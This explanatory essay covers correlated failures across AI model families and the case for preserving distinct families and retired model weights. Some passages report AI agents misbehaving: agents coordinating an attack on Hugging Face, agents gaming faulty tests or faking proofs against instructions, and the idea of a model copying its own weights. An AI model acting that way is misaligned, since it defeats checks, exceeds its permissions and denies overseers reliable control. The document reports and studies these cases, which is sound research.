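A model family is a line of AI models that share a developer, training data and methods, and usually descend from the same earlier models. Developers keep much of this ancestry secret. Most research on how families fail concerns language models, which learn to write by predicting the next piece of text in a very large body of existing writing.

Two model families may have different developers or training text. They may also have different architectures (the arrangement of calculations inside the model), although nearly all leading language models use the transformer architecture. Their developers may have trained them differently, especially in the later stage, when people or other models grade a model's answers and training reinforces the better ones. They may also differ in ancestry, because a developer can further train a model that someone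 else has published, or use distillation, which means training a new model to imitate the output of an existing one.

Customers can usually see only the developer's name, so they may not notice when different brands of AI model share a weakness, as different brands of hybrid corn did in 1970. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22 per cent of the questions in one test. They chose the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of those questions. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement of a direct link between the two models.

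### Allowing for chance

Two models' errors are correlated if one model is more likely to be wrong when the other is. How often two models agree does not show whether their errors are correlated, because good models often agree simply by being right. If each is right on 90 per cent of questions and their errors are independent, both will be right on 81 per cent and both wrong on 1 per cent, so their results will match on 82 per cent.

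Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, started from a correction that researchers had developed for image-recognition programs. For two models with accuracies a₁ and a₂, the agreement expected by chance is

c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

If the observed agreement is c_obs, the corrected score is

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

If the two models above in fact match on 91 per cent of questions, k is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. For two equally accurate models, k equals the correlation ρ in the earlier two-pump example.

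This score counts two wrong answers as agreement even if they differ. Goel and colleagues' own measure counts only identical answers as agreement, and uses the probability that each model gives to every option. On questions with ten options, two models that are each right 70 per cent of the time would choose the same answer by chance on 50 per cent of questions (0.49 + 0.09/9). If they did so on 75 per cent, the corrected score would again be 0.5.

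Identical errors do the most harm when models vote. If three of five models give different wrong answers, the correct answer can still win with two votes, but it loses if all three give the same wrong answer.

### Results from multiple-choice tests and forecasts

Kim and colleagues compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Helm, a public leaderboard, and the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. For each pair of models, they looked only at the questions that both got wrong. Each Helm question has three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would pick the same one a third of the time. The average pair gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by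 chance.

Shared origins explain part of this. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the match rate was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same developer and 7.6 points higher for models with the same base architecture, after controlling for the other measured characteristics. But accurate models also resembled each other without any known connection. On Helm, the match rate was about 13.5 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, but only 2.2 points higher when both came from the same company.

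Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those from other developers in its group. On two sets of difficult questions, more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after the correction for chance. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, so this later training may be part of the cause. Their preliminary analysis also suggested that switching from transformers to another architecture might not be enough to make errors more diverse.

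A customer who buys the two best models may therefore get less protection than one who buys two middling models, although the better models also make fewer errors in total. All these models date from early 2025 or earlier.

Different models' errors seem even more strongly linked in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, from three different companies, on 568 yes-or-no questions about events whose outcomes were known by the time of the study. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Possible causes include overlapping training data, similar grading of answers in later training, and their shared transformer architecture.

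These correlations are hard to interpret, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Suppose two forecasters know nothing about a set of events, half of which will happen. Each independently picks random probabilities around 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Their errors will still have a correlation of 0.86. To show that similarity between the models adds to the correlation, a study would have to compare it with the correlation between independent forecasters who were equally well informed.

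### Are the models alike, or are the questions hard?

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that all of them got wrong. If each model had been wrong on 70 per cent of questions, independently of the others, all 37 would have been wrong on about one question in 540,000. On some of the 160, every model chose the same wrong answer. The models may share a weakness, but the questions may also be unusually hard or misleading, and the answer key may be wrong for a few.

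Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that the verdict depends on how an analyst treats such questions. Monoculture here means that models agree more than they should, so any claim of it needs a baseline for how much they should agree. The two earlier studies, one of which Garg worked on, based theirs on the models' accuracy and the number of options.

Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and half are hard. Two models each get 90 per cent of the easy questions and 50 per cent of the hard ones right, and within each half their errors are independent. Each model is right on 70 per cent of questions overall, so the simple baseline predicts that both will be wrong on 9 per cent. In fact both are wrong on 13 per cent, and k is 0.19. An analyst who allowed for difficulty would find no correlation.

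Jo and colleagues made this allowance with item response theory, which examiners use to estimate each candidate's ability and each question's difficulty together. They treated every answer option as a separate item to also account for unusually tempting wrong answers. When they applied this method to data from the same two leaderboards, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and some of it changed from strongly positive to slightly negative.

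Their second experiment weakens the reassuring reading of the first. An analyst has to infer which questions are hard from how many models get them wrong. If all the models share a blind spot, the analyst will classify the questions they all miss as hard and conclude that the models are independent. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models on Helm, the models appeared almost uncorrelated, despite being closely related. The correlation emerged as other companies' models were added. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can make any pattern of agreement look like independence.

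The right baseline depends on the decision. A hospital that uses a second model to check the first needs to know how often both are wrong, whatever the cause. In the example, that is 13 per cent of the time. But if the hospital is considering replacing the second model with one from another family, it also needs to know why both fail. A model from another family could catch errors caused by a blind spot that the first two share, but it would help little with questions that are hard for every available model.

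Kim and colleagues also simulated a labour market with real CVs. Twenty employers with the same vacancy each picked a language model at random to rank the applicants, and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere. The figure would have been 0.3 per cent if the employers had ranked people independently, and 75 per cent if they had all used the same model.

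In *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, Gorecki and Hardt (2025) tested 50 models on six prediction tasks, with four versions of the instructions. Their results also fell between the extremes. The models were similar, but they rarely all rejected the same person. Rewording the instructions produced some variety even within a single model.

Equally accurate models can disagree about individual cases, so developers could in principle have more variety without losing accuracy. But according to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), standard training often doesn't produce this variety unless developers aim for it.

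### Similar answers to open questions

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 language models 100 requests with no single right answer, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 responses to each request from every model. They compared the responses using a program that turns text into lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. On a scale where 1 is the closest match, the average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3, from China, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.81 and used several identical phrases to advertise a phone case.

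For comparison, that study used randomly paired responses, which scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that two answers to the same request will always look similar compared with answers to unrelated requests. They examined pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. Between 20 and 32 per cent of those pairs still scored above 0.8, the level the earlier study had treated as a sign of convergence. The revised version of *Artificial Hivemind* now describes the random pairs as a reference for the scale rather than a matched baseline.

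The criticism explains only part of the effect, because pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, about 80 per cent of the 750 responses compared it to a river. But neither team collected answers from people, who may also favour that comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the wording of a request reliably increased variety, so some of the sameness depends on how people use the models.

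Similar prose is evidence about shared errors only if models that write alike also tend to be wrong in the same cases. Repeating a metaphor is not itself the kind of failure that a hedge across model families is meant to protect against.

### Choosing models that fail differently

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how differently 38 models from 20 providers responded to 100 open-ended requests. They then checked whether those differences predicted shared wrong answers on unrelated tests.

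Their measure uses file compression. A compression program shortens a text by exploiting its patterns, so two texts with similar patterns take up less space together than apart. If C is the compressed length, the distance between texts x and y is

[C(x and y together) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)] / the larger of C(x) and C(y)

Suppose x compresses to 100 bytes and y to 120. If the two together compress to 150, the distance is (150 − 100) / 120 = 0.42. If they share no patterns and together take 220, the distance is 1.

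Two texts can also seem close because they have similar lengths or use the same characters. Tieman and Markou therefore shuffled each response, which destroyed its order but kept its length and contents. They then removed the part of the distance that they could predict from the shuffled texts. The remaining distance reflects how each model organises its responses, and they treated it as a sign of how differently two models produce their answers.

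Tieman and Markou next gave all 38 models ten families of tests, including school mathematics, graduate-level science and questions built around popular misconceptions. Each model answered every question five times. For each of the 703 pairs of models, they took the cases where at least one model was wrong and calculated how often both gave the same wrong answer. They corrected this rate for chance, using the other models' wrong answers to estimate how likely models were to choose each wrong option.

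Pairs of models that differed more on the compression measure shared fewer wrong answers. The average association across the ten test families was −0.216 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.309 to −0.122), after controlling for the models' accuracy and the difference in meaning between their responses. The association was negative in all ten families, but clearly different from zero in only four. The average association accounts for roughly 5 per cent of the variation that the other factors leave unexplained.

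The figure also depends on how well meaning is measured. With two better programs for comparing meaning, the association weakened to −0.128 and −0.106. It strengthened to between −0.25 and −0.34 in versions that removed each model's individual habits and kept only the relation between the two models. Difference in meaning, which Jiang and colleagues had measured, predicted almost nothing by itself (−0.019).

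Question difficulty is a weaker objection to Tieman and Markou's study than to the earlier ones. They compared different pairs of models on the same questions, so questions that are hard for every model cannot easily explain why some pairs shared fewer errors than others.

Tieman and Markou then tested whether the measure could help someone choose a team of models. From the 501,942 possible teams of five out of 38 models, they took the 200 most diverse on their measure and compared them with equally accurate teams, counting an answer only if at least three of the five models gave it.

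| Result per 100 questions | Teams chosen for diversity | Equally accurate teams |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 72.4 | 71.6 |
| Wrong answers | 11.4 | 12.7 |
| No majority | 16.2 | 15.7 |

The diverse teams gave about 10% fewer wrong answers. Much of the gain comes from voting, because a wrong majority forms less often when the models err in different ways. All five models were wrong on only 0.39 fewer questions per 100. When Tieman and Markou required four models to agree, the diverse teams answered fewer questions and were no more accurate on the ones they answered.

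The benefit is real but small, partly because the models varied little. Tieman and Markou suspect that shared training data, architectures and methods, and perhaps distillation, have made models more alike. They tested only questions with a fixed answer.

### Learning from each other's output

Developers train language models on internet text, some of which earlier models wrote. A model trained repeatedly on its own output gets worse because each round loses some information and adds some errors. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (December 2025), Hodel and West tested whether having several models slows this decline.

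Hodel and West divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model and trained each copy on its share. They then had the models generate new text, pooled and shuffled it, and divided it among the models for the next round of training. After each of ten rounds, they measured how well the models predicted real text held out from training.

A single model did best at first because it was trained on all the data, while each model in a group was trained on only a fraction. It then deteriorated quickly. The group of 16 started badly but improved. Averaged over all ten rounds, a group of four did best for both kinds of model that Hodel and West tried.

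The best number of models therefore depended on how long the process ran. For one kind of model, a single copy was best only when the process ran for fewer than four rounds. When Hodel and West extended that experiment to 20 rounds, the best number kept rising. Larger models and more data increased the advantage of diversity, and replacing a tenth of the generated text with fresh human writing did not remove it.

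The experiment shows that variety can limit a shared decline, but it provides less evidence about distinct model families, because every copy in a group came from the same parent and differed only in which part of the text it was trained on. The main models were also small, with about 125 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while today's leading models are thousands of times larger.

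### Inherited and acquired correlation

Models can fail together because they inherited the same weakness from their data, their training or the earlier models they derive from. They can also acquire the same behaviour after release, by communicating or by reading each other's work. Testing each model separately can detect only the inherited weaknesses.

Copies of one model are the extreme case of inheritance. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well agents, which are AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves, could exploit software flaws. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and some 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that about 95 per cent of the agents involved were instances of one internal research model, and nearly all the rest were instances of another OpenAI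 model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the 533 agents active on their message board before the attack, more than 90 per cent joined it, so the agents' decisions to take part were far from independent.

The agents were also sharing plans, so inheritance cannot be the whole explanation. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and most never used the board. Those that did had usually received a task they could not complete honestly. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The 90 per cent therefore describes a self-selected group and would be a poor estimate of how likely a randomly chosen copy of the model is to join an attack.

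Experiments can separate these causes. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests for their code was faulty. An agent could report the fault, submit honest code that failed the test, or cheat by writing code to pass it, which the instructions forbade. When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated, compared with 33 per cent in the first round when they worked in teams.

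Those team members had not copied anyone, because the shared record of their teammates' work was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. A shared instruction can therefore make agents fail together even if they never communicate.

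Vaid also reports causal evidence that cheating spreads between agents. From the second round on, the record listed the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round and labelled any code that passed the tests as accepted. An agent that opened the record could therefore see when a teammate's cheat had succeeded.

Such copying does not always reach every agent. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents working on mathematical proofs with a shared library. One discovered how to change the meaning of a theorem's symbols so that the theorem became trivially true. The library automatically stored the fraudulent proofs, and agents looking for good techniques found them there, but 86 of the 100 agents did not cheat.

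The two kinds of correlation call for different precautions. Using several model families can reduce inherited correlation, but agents from different families may still acquire the same habit if they read the same instructions or the same record. Keeping agents apart prevents them from copying each other, but does not remove flaws they already shared.

### From test questions to rare disasters

Models get test questions wrong often enough for researchers to compare their mistakes. The failures that would justify a costly hedge, such as an agent sabotaging a computer system, should be much rarer. When failures are rare, even a weak correlation between two models removes most of the protection the second model seems to offer.

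Suppose each of two models fails severely in one task out of 10,000. The formula for two items failing together gives these results:

| Correlation between severe failures | Chance that both models fail on the same task |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 million |
| 0.001 | 1 in 9 million |
| 0.01 | 1 in 1 million |
| 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 20,000 |

A correlation of 0.01 would be almost undetectable in an ordinary test, but it makes a joint failure about a hundred times as likely as it would be if the models failed independently. A test the size of Helm is far too small to measure such rare joint failures. Even if two models attempted 14,042 tasks and never failed together, their true joint failure rate could be as high as about 1 in 4,700.

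Even a larger test would not show whether model families share severe failures if its questions measured a different kind of failure. A model may choose a wrong answer because it lacks a fact or the wording misleads it, whereas it may sabotage a system because its training rewarded success regardless of the consequences. Two families could have similar gaps in knowledge but very different inclinations to cheat, or the reverse. Their severe failures could therefore be more or less correlated than the benchmarks suggest.

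Attackers add another difficulty because they choose their inputs deliberately. Two models may rarely fail together on ordinary requests, but an attacker who finds one request that defeats both can use it repeatedly.

Benchmark errors can still show that a different brand doesn't guarantee an independent model. They can also identify pairs, such as text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, that are so alike that one would be a poor backup for the other. But two models that make different mistakes on test questions may still fail together in other uses. Tieman and Markou only hypothesize that their result extends to groups of agents, where one model's output becomes another's input and shared biases can build up.

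## Does the argument support preserving distinct AI model families?

Nobody appears to have published the full argument that society should preserve distinct AI model families for their quasi-option value. The closest work either applies option reasoning to other decisions about AI, or argues for keeping old models but does not address how different they are from the models still in use.

Li's *Metis AI* (2026) cites Arrow and Fisher's 1974 paper in discussing computer tasks whose consequences nobody can undo, such as committing a patient to chemotherapy. Li warns that a system built to maximise expected value will commit too early in such cases. This discussion is about whether a system should act, not which models people should keep.

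Most of the other applications are about timing. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) finds that society should adopt a risky technology gradually when it can learn about the risks over time. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) shows with a two-period model that a firm may also have reason to delay, because a system it installs today may benefit little from next year's progress. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) treats a developer's product releases as options, some of which are more costly to reverse than others.

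Some harms from AI, such as the replacement of workers, are hard to assess without deploying it in a real market. The economist Joshua Gans therefore sees little sense in slowing down if society can withdraw the technology later, according to *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* in Economic Policy. His argument is weaker if society can't withdraw it.

Option reasoning has also led to different advice about regulation. *The value of waiting*, from the American think tank AEI, uses it to argue for holding back on new AI laws. *Radical Optionality* argues that governments should build the capacity to regulate now, because they may otherwise act too late. A government could follow both if building capacity did not commit it to any particular rule.

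The comparison with biodiversity has a separate history. *Culture in the Code* (Schmer-Galunder, 2026) compares AI to the German forests that eighteenth-century foresters replanted in regular rows to produce more timber. Output rose, but the new forests were more vulnerable to disease and storms, and the damage took generations to become visible. Schmer-Galunder concludes that a lack of diversity in AI is a risk to the whole system. The paper is mainly about whose culture and language the models reflect, and it does not estimate what another model family would be worth.

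Hodel and West borrowed a measure from ecology, Hill–Shannon diversity, for their experiment on models trained on each other's output. It is e raised to the power of the entropy, and it gives an effective number of models. Two models with equal shares count as 2, while two with shares of 90 and 10 per cent count as about 1.4. In its basic form, the index ignores how different the models are, so two near-copies with different brand names count as much as two unrelated models.

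Proposals to store old models come closest to quasi-option value. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, recommend keeping enough information about the most advanced AIs to reconstruct them, so that people could later revive them and improve their existence. Anthropic gives a similar reason in its November 2025 *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, saying it does not want to be "irreversibly closing any doors". The company is uncertain whether its models have welfare and hopes to know more before deciding what it owes them.

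That reasoning contains the main elements of QOV: deletion is irreversible, the facts are uncertain, and people may learn more while they can still act. But the reasoning applies to each model separately, and would be just as strong if all the models were nearly identical.

The argument also assumes that storing a model prevents the loss. *Model weight preservation* questions this by comparing a stored model to stored DNA. If scientists used a dead person's DNA to create happy people, the dead person would still not have survived. Likewise, if anything in an AI system has interests, it may be a particular machine running the model or a single conversation, and keeping a copy of the model would save neither.

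### A file, a service or a living line

Preserving a model family could mean storing its weights, keeping the model in service, or continuing its development by retaining its staff, data and tools and continuing to train it.

Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training. Once the last copy is gone, nobody can recover them exactly without a nearly complete record of how the developer produced them. Bostrom and Shulman would therefore also keep the training data and the random seeds used in training. They suggest that spending on such storage be perhaps 0.1 per cent of the cost of running an AI.

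The weights alone cost much less to keep. *Model weight preservation* reports that three AI models, when asked the cost of storing one copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5, each estimated less than $100 a year. Estimates from chatbots are weak evidence, but the scale is plausible, since a trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. *Proof of retention* puts the cost of storage with spare copies at well under 0.1 per cent of the cost of training.

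To use a stored model, people need its architecture, the code that runs it, and machines on which that code still works, as well as the stored file. Seed banks face a similar problem, because someone has to grow the stored seed. After ICARDA, an agricultural research centre, lost its genebank in Syria during the civil war, its staff rebuilt the collection in Morocco and Lebanon by growing duplicates stored in the Arctic. CGIAR's *The Svalbard Global Seed Vault* credits both the staff and the vault with saving thousands of crop samples.

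Keeping a model in service costs far more than storing it, because service requires expensive chips and maintenance even when few people use the model. Anthropic reports that the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available rise roughly in proportion to the number of models. Withdrawing a model is reversible as long as someone keeps the weights, so QOV is a much better argument for storing models than for keeping them in service.

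Keeping a model in continuous service lets users turn to it at once and keep discovering its faults, whereas nobody discovers anything new about a model stored unused on a disk.

If a customer has built its systems around one AI model, another model on the market may be a poor substitute. Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course?*, uses the term "retained option value" for the practical alternatives that remain after an institution commits itself to a technology. Leaving a cloud provider, for example, may mean rewriting applications, moving large amounts of data, replacing security and monitoring services, and retraining staff. A hospital that depends on one AI supplier in this way could have a contract with a second and still be unable to switch before patients were harmed.

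Continuing to develop a model family is the only form of preservation that can keep it competitive. It is also by far the most expensive, since it requires much of what an AI company spends its money on. If development stops, a determined government or company could hire new people and start again, so the loss is irreversible only in the practical sense that rebuilding may take too long. Li describes engineers' familiarity with a particular system as knowledge that manuals cannot fully record but other competent people could acquire with enough time and effort. Much of what a development team knows is probably like this.

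Funding the continued development of a model family does not guarantee that it stays distinct. Its developers may buy the same data as their rivals, adopt the same methods, or train on rival models' output. Storing a family's weights preserves its differences, but the stored model falls further behind newer ones every year. Unlike the neglected species in Kassar and Lasserre's model, a stored AI model cannot overtake the leader unless someone resumes its training.

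A substitute's readiness matters most when harm builds up over time. Suppose a flaw in the leading family would cause 1,000 units of harm, spread evenly over ten months, and people need three months to notice it. If an equally good substitute is already in service and they can switch at once, they avoid seven months of harm, or 700 units. If they need another two months to restore a stored model, they avoid 500. If they need a year to rebuild a line of development, they avoid none.

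### What developers do with retired models

Anthropic has usually deprecated models, meaning scheduled them for withdrawal, about a year after release, according to its *Adapting to new model personas after deprecations*. The company has promised to keep the weights of every model it has released to the public, and of every model it uses significantly inside the company from November 2025 on, for at least as long as the company exists.

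In Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, the company promises to preserve model weights except in extreme cases, such as a legal duty to delete them. Anthropic also says it will look for a way to preserve them if the company ceases to exist. This matters because a model family is most likely to disappear when its developer fails.

Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, 22 months after releasing it, but kept it available to paying subscribers and, on request, to software developers. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic explains that users and researchers found this model unusually interesting, and does not promise to keep other models available in the same way.

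These policies preserve successive generations of Claude rather than distinct model families. Later generations may share a flaw with earlier ones through inheritance or similar training. An old Claude model may well be free of a recently introduced flaw, but it offers less protection against one present from the start.

Outsiders also have to take the promise on trust. *Proof of retention* points out that a developer could delete a retired model without anyone finding out, and proposes cryptographic checks that would work rather like a public notary.

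When Anthropic announced its policy, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that it went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs. Vale's *AI model history is being lost* recounts how OpenAI has withdrawn many of its models from public use. Withdrawn models are not necessarily deleted, however. In August 2025, OpenAI brought back GPT-4o after users protested against its replacement by GPT-5.

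Open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download, are much harder to lose. Vale notes that a developer's decision to retire such a model does not affect people who run it on their own machines. Once many people hold copies, no company can delete them all. An obscure model could still vanish if its hosting site closed and nobody had kept the file, and the file is of little use if nobody can run it. Developers also rarely publish all the training data, and publishing a model cannot preserve the team that built it.

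Publishing a model's weights is also irreversible. If the developer discovers a dangerous flaw a year later, it can correct its own service but cannot recall the copies others have downloaded.

### What a second family is worth

Suppose each of two model families has a 0.1 chance of a disabling flaw, and being left without a working substitute would cost 1,000. With only one family, the expected loss is 0.1 × 1,000 = 100. With two, the loss occurs only if both have such a flaw. Using the formula for two items failing together, the expected loss becomes

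1,000 × (0.01 + 0.09ρ) = 10 + 90ρ

The second family is therefore worth 90(1 − ρ), before subtracting the cost of keeping it. This assumes the second family is as good as the model it replaces. A family that has fallen behind might recover only 40 per cent of the loss.

| Correlation ρ | Value of an up-to-date spare | Value of a spare that recovers 40% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 36 | 54 |
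| 0.5 | 45 | 18 | 27 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 3.6 | 5.4 |

If a family's weights are already in storage, the most that anyone should pay to keep the family up to date is the difference in value between an up-to-date spare and the stored weights. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 and keeping the family up to date costs 30. An up-to-date spare is worth 45, so the expense would be justified if no weights were stored. But the stored weights already provide 18 of that value at almost no cost, so keeping the family up to date adds only 27, which is less than it costs.

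All of these values also depend on people noticing the flaw in time. If the chance of that is 50%, every figure in the table halves. If people notice the flaw only after the harm is done, switching to the second family has no value, however different that family is.

A third family adds much less than the second. If all three fail independently, the chance that none works falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, so the third is worth 9. If half the risk comes from a cause that affects every family alike, the second is worth 45 and the third 4.5. This closely parallels the low value of the marginal species. A sixth family would add little to five good and reasonably independent ones.

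Nobody knows the correlation between severe failures, and Jo and colleagues showed that even the correlation in test results depends on the analyst's baseline and choice of models. An analyst can still average over possible values of ρ, because the spare's value falls linearly as ρ rises. If the analyst guesses that ρ is equally likely to be 0 or 0.9, an up-to-date spare is worth (90 + 9) / 2 = 49.5, but a poor guess would make that average unreliable.

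### When one bad model is enough

A substitute model is valuable when the danger is having no working model, but a single bad model is enough to cause some disasters. If one company's system helped a terrorist build a biological weapon, a well-behaved system from another company would not reverse the deaths.

In such cases the relevant figure is the chance that at least one of the two families has the flaw:

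0.1 + 0.1 − (0.01 + 0.09ρ) = 0.19 − 0.09ρ

If each model family has a 0.1 chance of having a given flaw, the chance that at least one of two families has it is 0.19 if they fail independently and 0.1 if their failures are perfectly correlated. Adding an independent family to a single existing one therefore nearly doubles the risk, while adding an identical family leaves it unchanged.

If a disaster of this sort also caused a loss of 1,000, a second family in general use would add 90(1 − ρ) to the expected loss, exactly the amount it subtracts when the danger is being left without a substitute. A higher correlation reduces both effects in the same proportion, so ρ doesn't determine which is larger. If each kind of flaw is equally likely, variety does more harm than good whenever a disaster from one bad model would be worse than having no working model. For someone worried mainly about catastrophic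 misuse or loss of control, this objection is more serious than any doubt about ρ.

The result also depends on how people use the second family. If each family has a 0.1 chance of failing disastrously, the failures are independent, and either family can act alone, the chance of disaster is 0.19. If one family has to approve each action the other proposes, both must fail, and the chance falls to 0.01. With a correlation of 0.5 between failures, the chances are 0.145 when either can act alone and 0.055 when one must approve. Adding a second family therefore increases the danger if it can act alone, but can reduce it if it serves as a check, provided that an attacker cannot find an input that defeats both.

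Storage avoids most of the added risk because a model that isn't running can do no harm. Suppose a dangerous model in a secure store has a 1 in 100 chance of getting out, and an old spare would recover 40 per cent of the loss from having no substitute. If the families are independent, storage is worth 36 and adds 0.09 × 0.01 = 0.0009 to the chance of disaster. Ignoring the risk the spare would pose once restored, storage is worthwhile unless the loss from a disaster would exceed 40,000. For an up-to-date spare in general use, the limit is a loss of 1,000.

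### Theft and competition

The 1 in 100 chance is an assumption. The security risk may be the biggest drawback of keeping some models. In *On model weight preservation*, Olle Häggström imagines that a developer discovers extremely dangerous abilities in a model it has already released and needs to shut the model down quickly. Keeping the weights might then be reckless, because thieves could steal them, or the model or another AI could copy them elsewhere. Häggström thinks this situation is plausible enough that Anthropic should not have made its promise.

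Even a small risk of theft can cost far more than storing the model. If a model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being stolen each year, and its theft would do $100 billion of damage, the expected loss would be $10 million a year, 100,000 times the $100 estimate for storage. The stored smallpox virus poses the same problem.

This is a strong reason to delete a few models but a weak one for most, because a retired model is usually less capable than those already on sale and a thief would gain less from it. *Model weight preservation* finds Häggström's concern fairly compelling and suggests that a promise with safety exceptions would be more credible than an absolute one. Anthropic's exception for extreme cases partly follows this suggestion, although its only example is a legal duty to delete.

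Another answer, from a reader of Häggström's essay, was to keep a dangerous model offline in a maximum-security facility, let safety researchers study it there for a time, and then delete it. A fixed deletion date would limit the total risk of theft while allowing researchers to learn why the model had become dangerous.

Restricting access also has a drawback, because it determines who holds the option. Tewari notes that a real option requires a credible right to act later, a limit on possible losses, and a meaningful decision still to come. If a company stores its old weights privately, that right belongs to the company. A hospital or government that needed the model in an emergency would have to ask for it, and the company might refuse to help a competitor's customers. A public claim on stored models would require a contract or a law.

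Competition has so far preserved several model families without any conservation policy, because each company wants its own. But no company receives the full benefit of maintaining a family that others could fall back on. Like Weitzman's farmers, who planted too much of the most profitable crop, each developer has a reason to imitate whatever works best and to stop funding a family that no longer covers its costs.

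Paying developers to keep more lines at the frontier could correct this, but it could also intensify a dangerous race. Under ordinary option theory, extreme uncertainty is a reason to delay, yet the United States and China are speeding up their investment in AI. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan explains this with a model of a contest in which each side tries to move first. A subsidy that brought another competitor into such a contest might hasten the disaster its supporters wanted to insure against, while paying for a vault would have no comparable effect.

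### When it is a hedge and when it is a quasi-option

Using two families side by side is a hedge, and it works even if nobody learns anything. Suppose half of a country's hospitals rely on each family, neither half can switch, and the damage is proportional to the number of hospitals affected. The country is then like the farmer who divided a field between two varieties of wheat. Its expected loss is no lower than with one family, but it is less likely to lose everything at once, unless the two families' flaws are perfectly correlated.

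If every hospital instead uses the leading family and can move to a spare, the spare's value is QOV. Hospitals that would never learn of a flaw would stay with the leading family, so the spare would be worth nothing to them. If they would learn of it in time, the spare would be worth 90(1 − ρ). News of the flaw comes from using the leading family and arrives whether or not anyone has deleted the spare, so this is independent learning. The spare's own flaws are harder to discover without running it, which is a reason for regular trials. (An automatic system that switches without anyone's decision would provide the same amount as insurance, as the second pump did in the flooded cellar.)

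This QOV also depends on people being unable to replace the old spare model in time. If they could find or build a substitute that recovered 30 per cent of the loss, a spare that recovered 40 per cent would add only 10 percentage points. If the flaws are independent, the spare would then be worth 9 instead of 36. Rebuilding is a poor alternative when it takes years, but a rival model already on sale may be a good one.

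Old models are most clearly quasi-options when they serve as research material. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* acknowledges that retirement deprives researchers of models they need for continuing and comparative studies, and Häggström considers this a fairly uncontroversial reason to keep them. Someone may develop a better method of finding hidden flaws ten years from now, whether or not today's models still exist. Researchers could then use it to find out when a flaw first appeared and which change in training caused it, but only in models whose weights had been kept.

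For this purpose, an old model does not have to be competitive or ready at short notice, and outside researchers could test it under supervision without receiving a copy. Storing one for twenty years at $100 a year costs $2,000. That is worthwhile if the model has more than a 1 in 500 chance of enabling a study worth $1 million, as long as the risk of theft is negligible.

A high correlation is no disadvantage here either, because closely related models make the best comparisons. A complete archive of one company's models would therefore suit this research well, but could leave the company's customers without a substitute if all its models shared a flaw.
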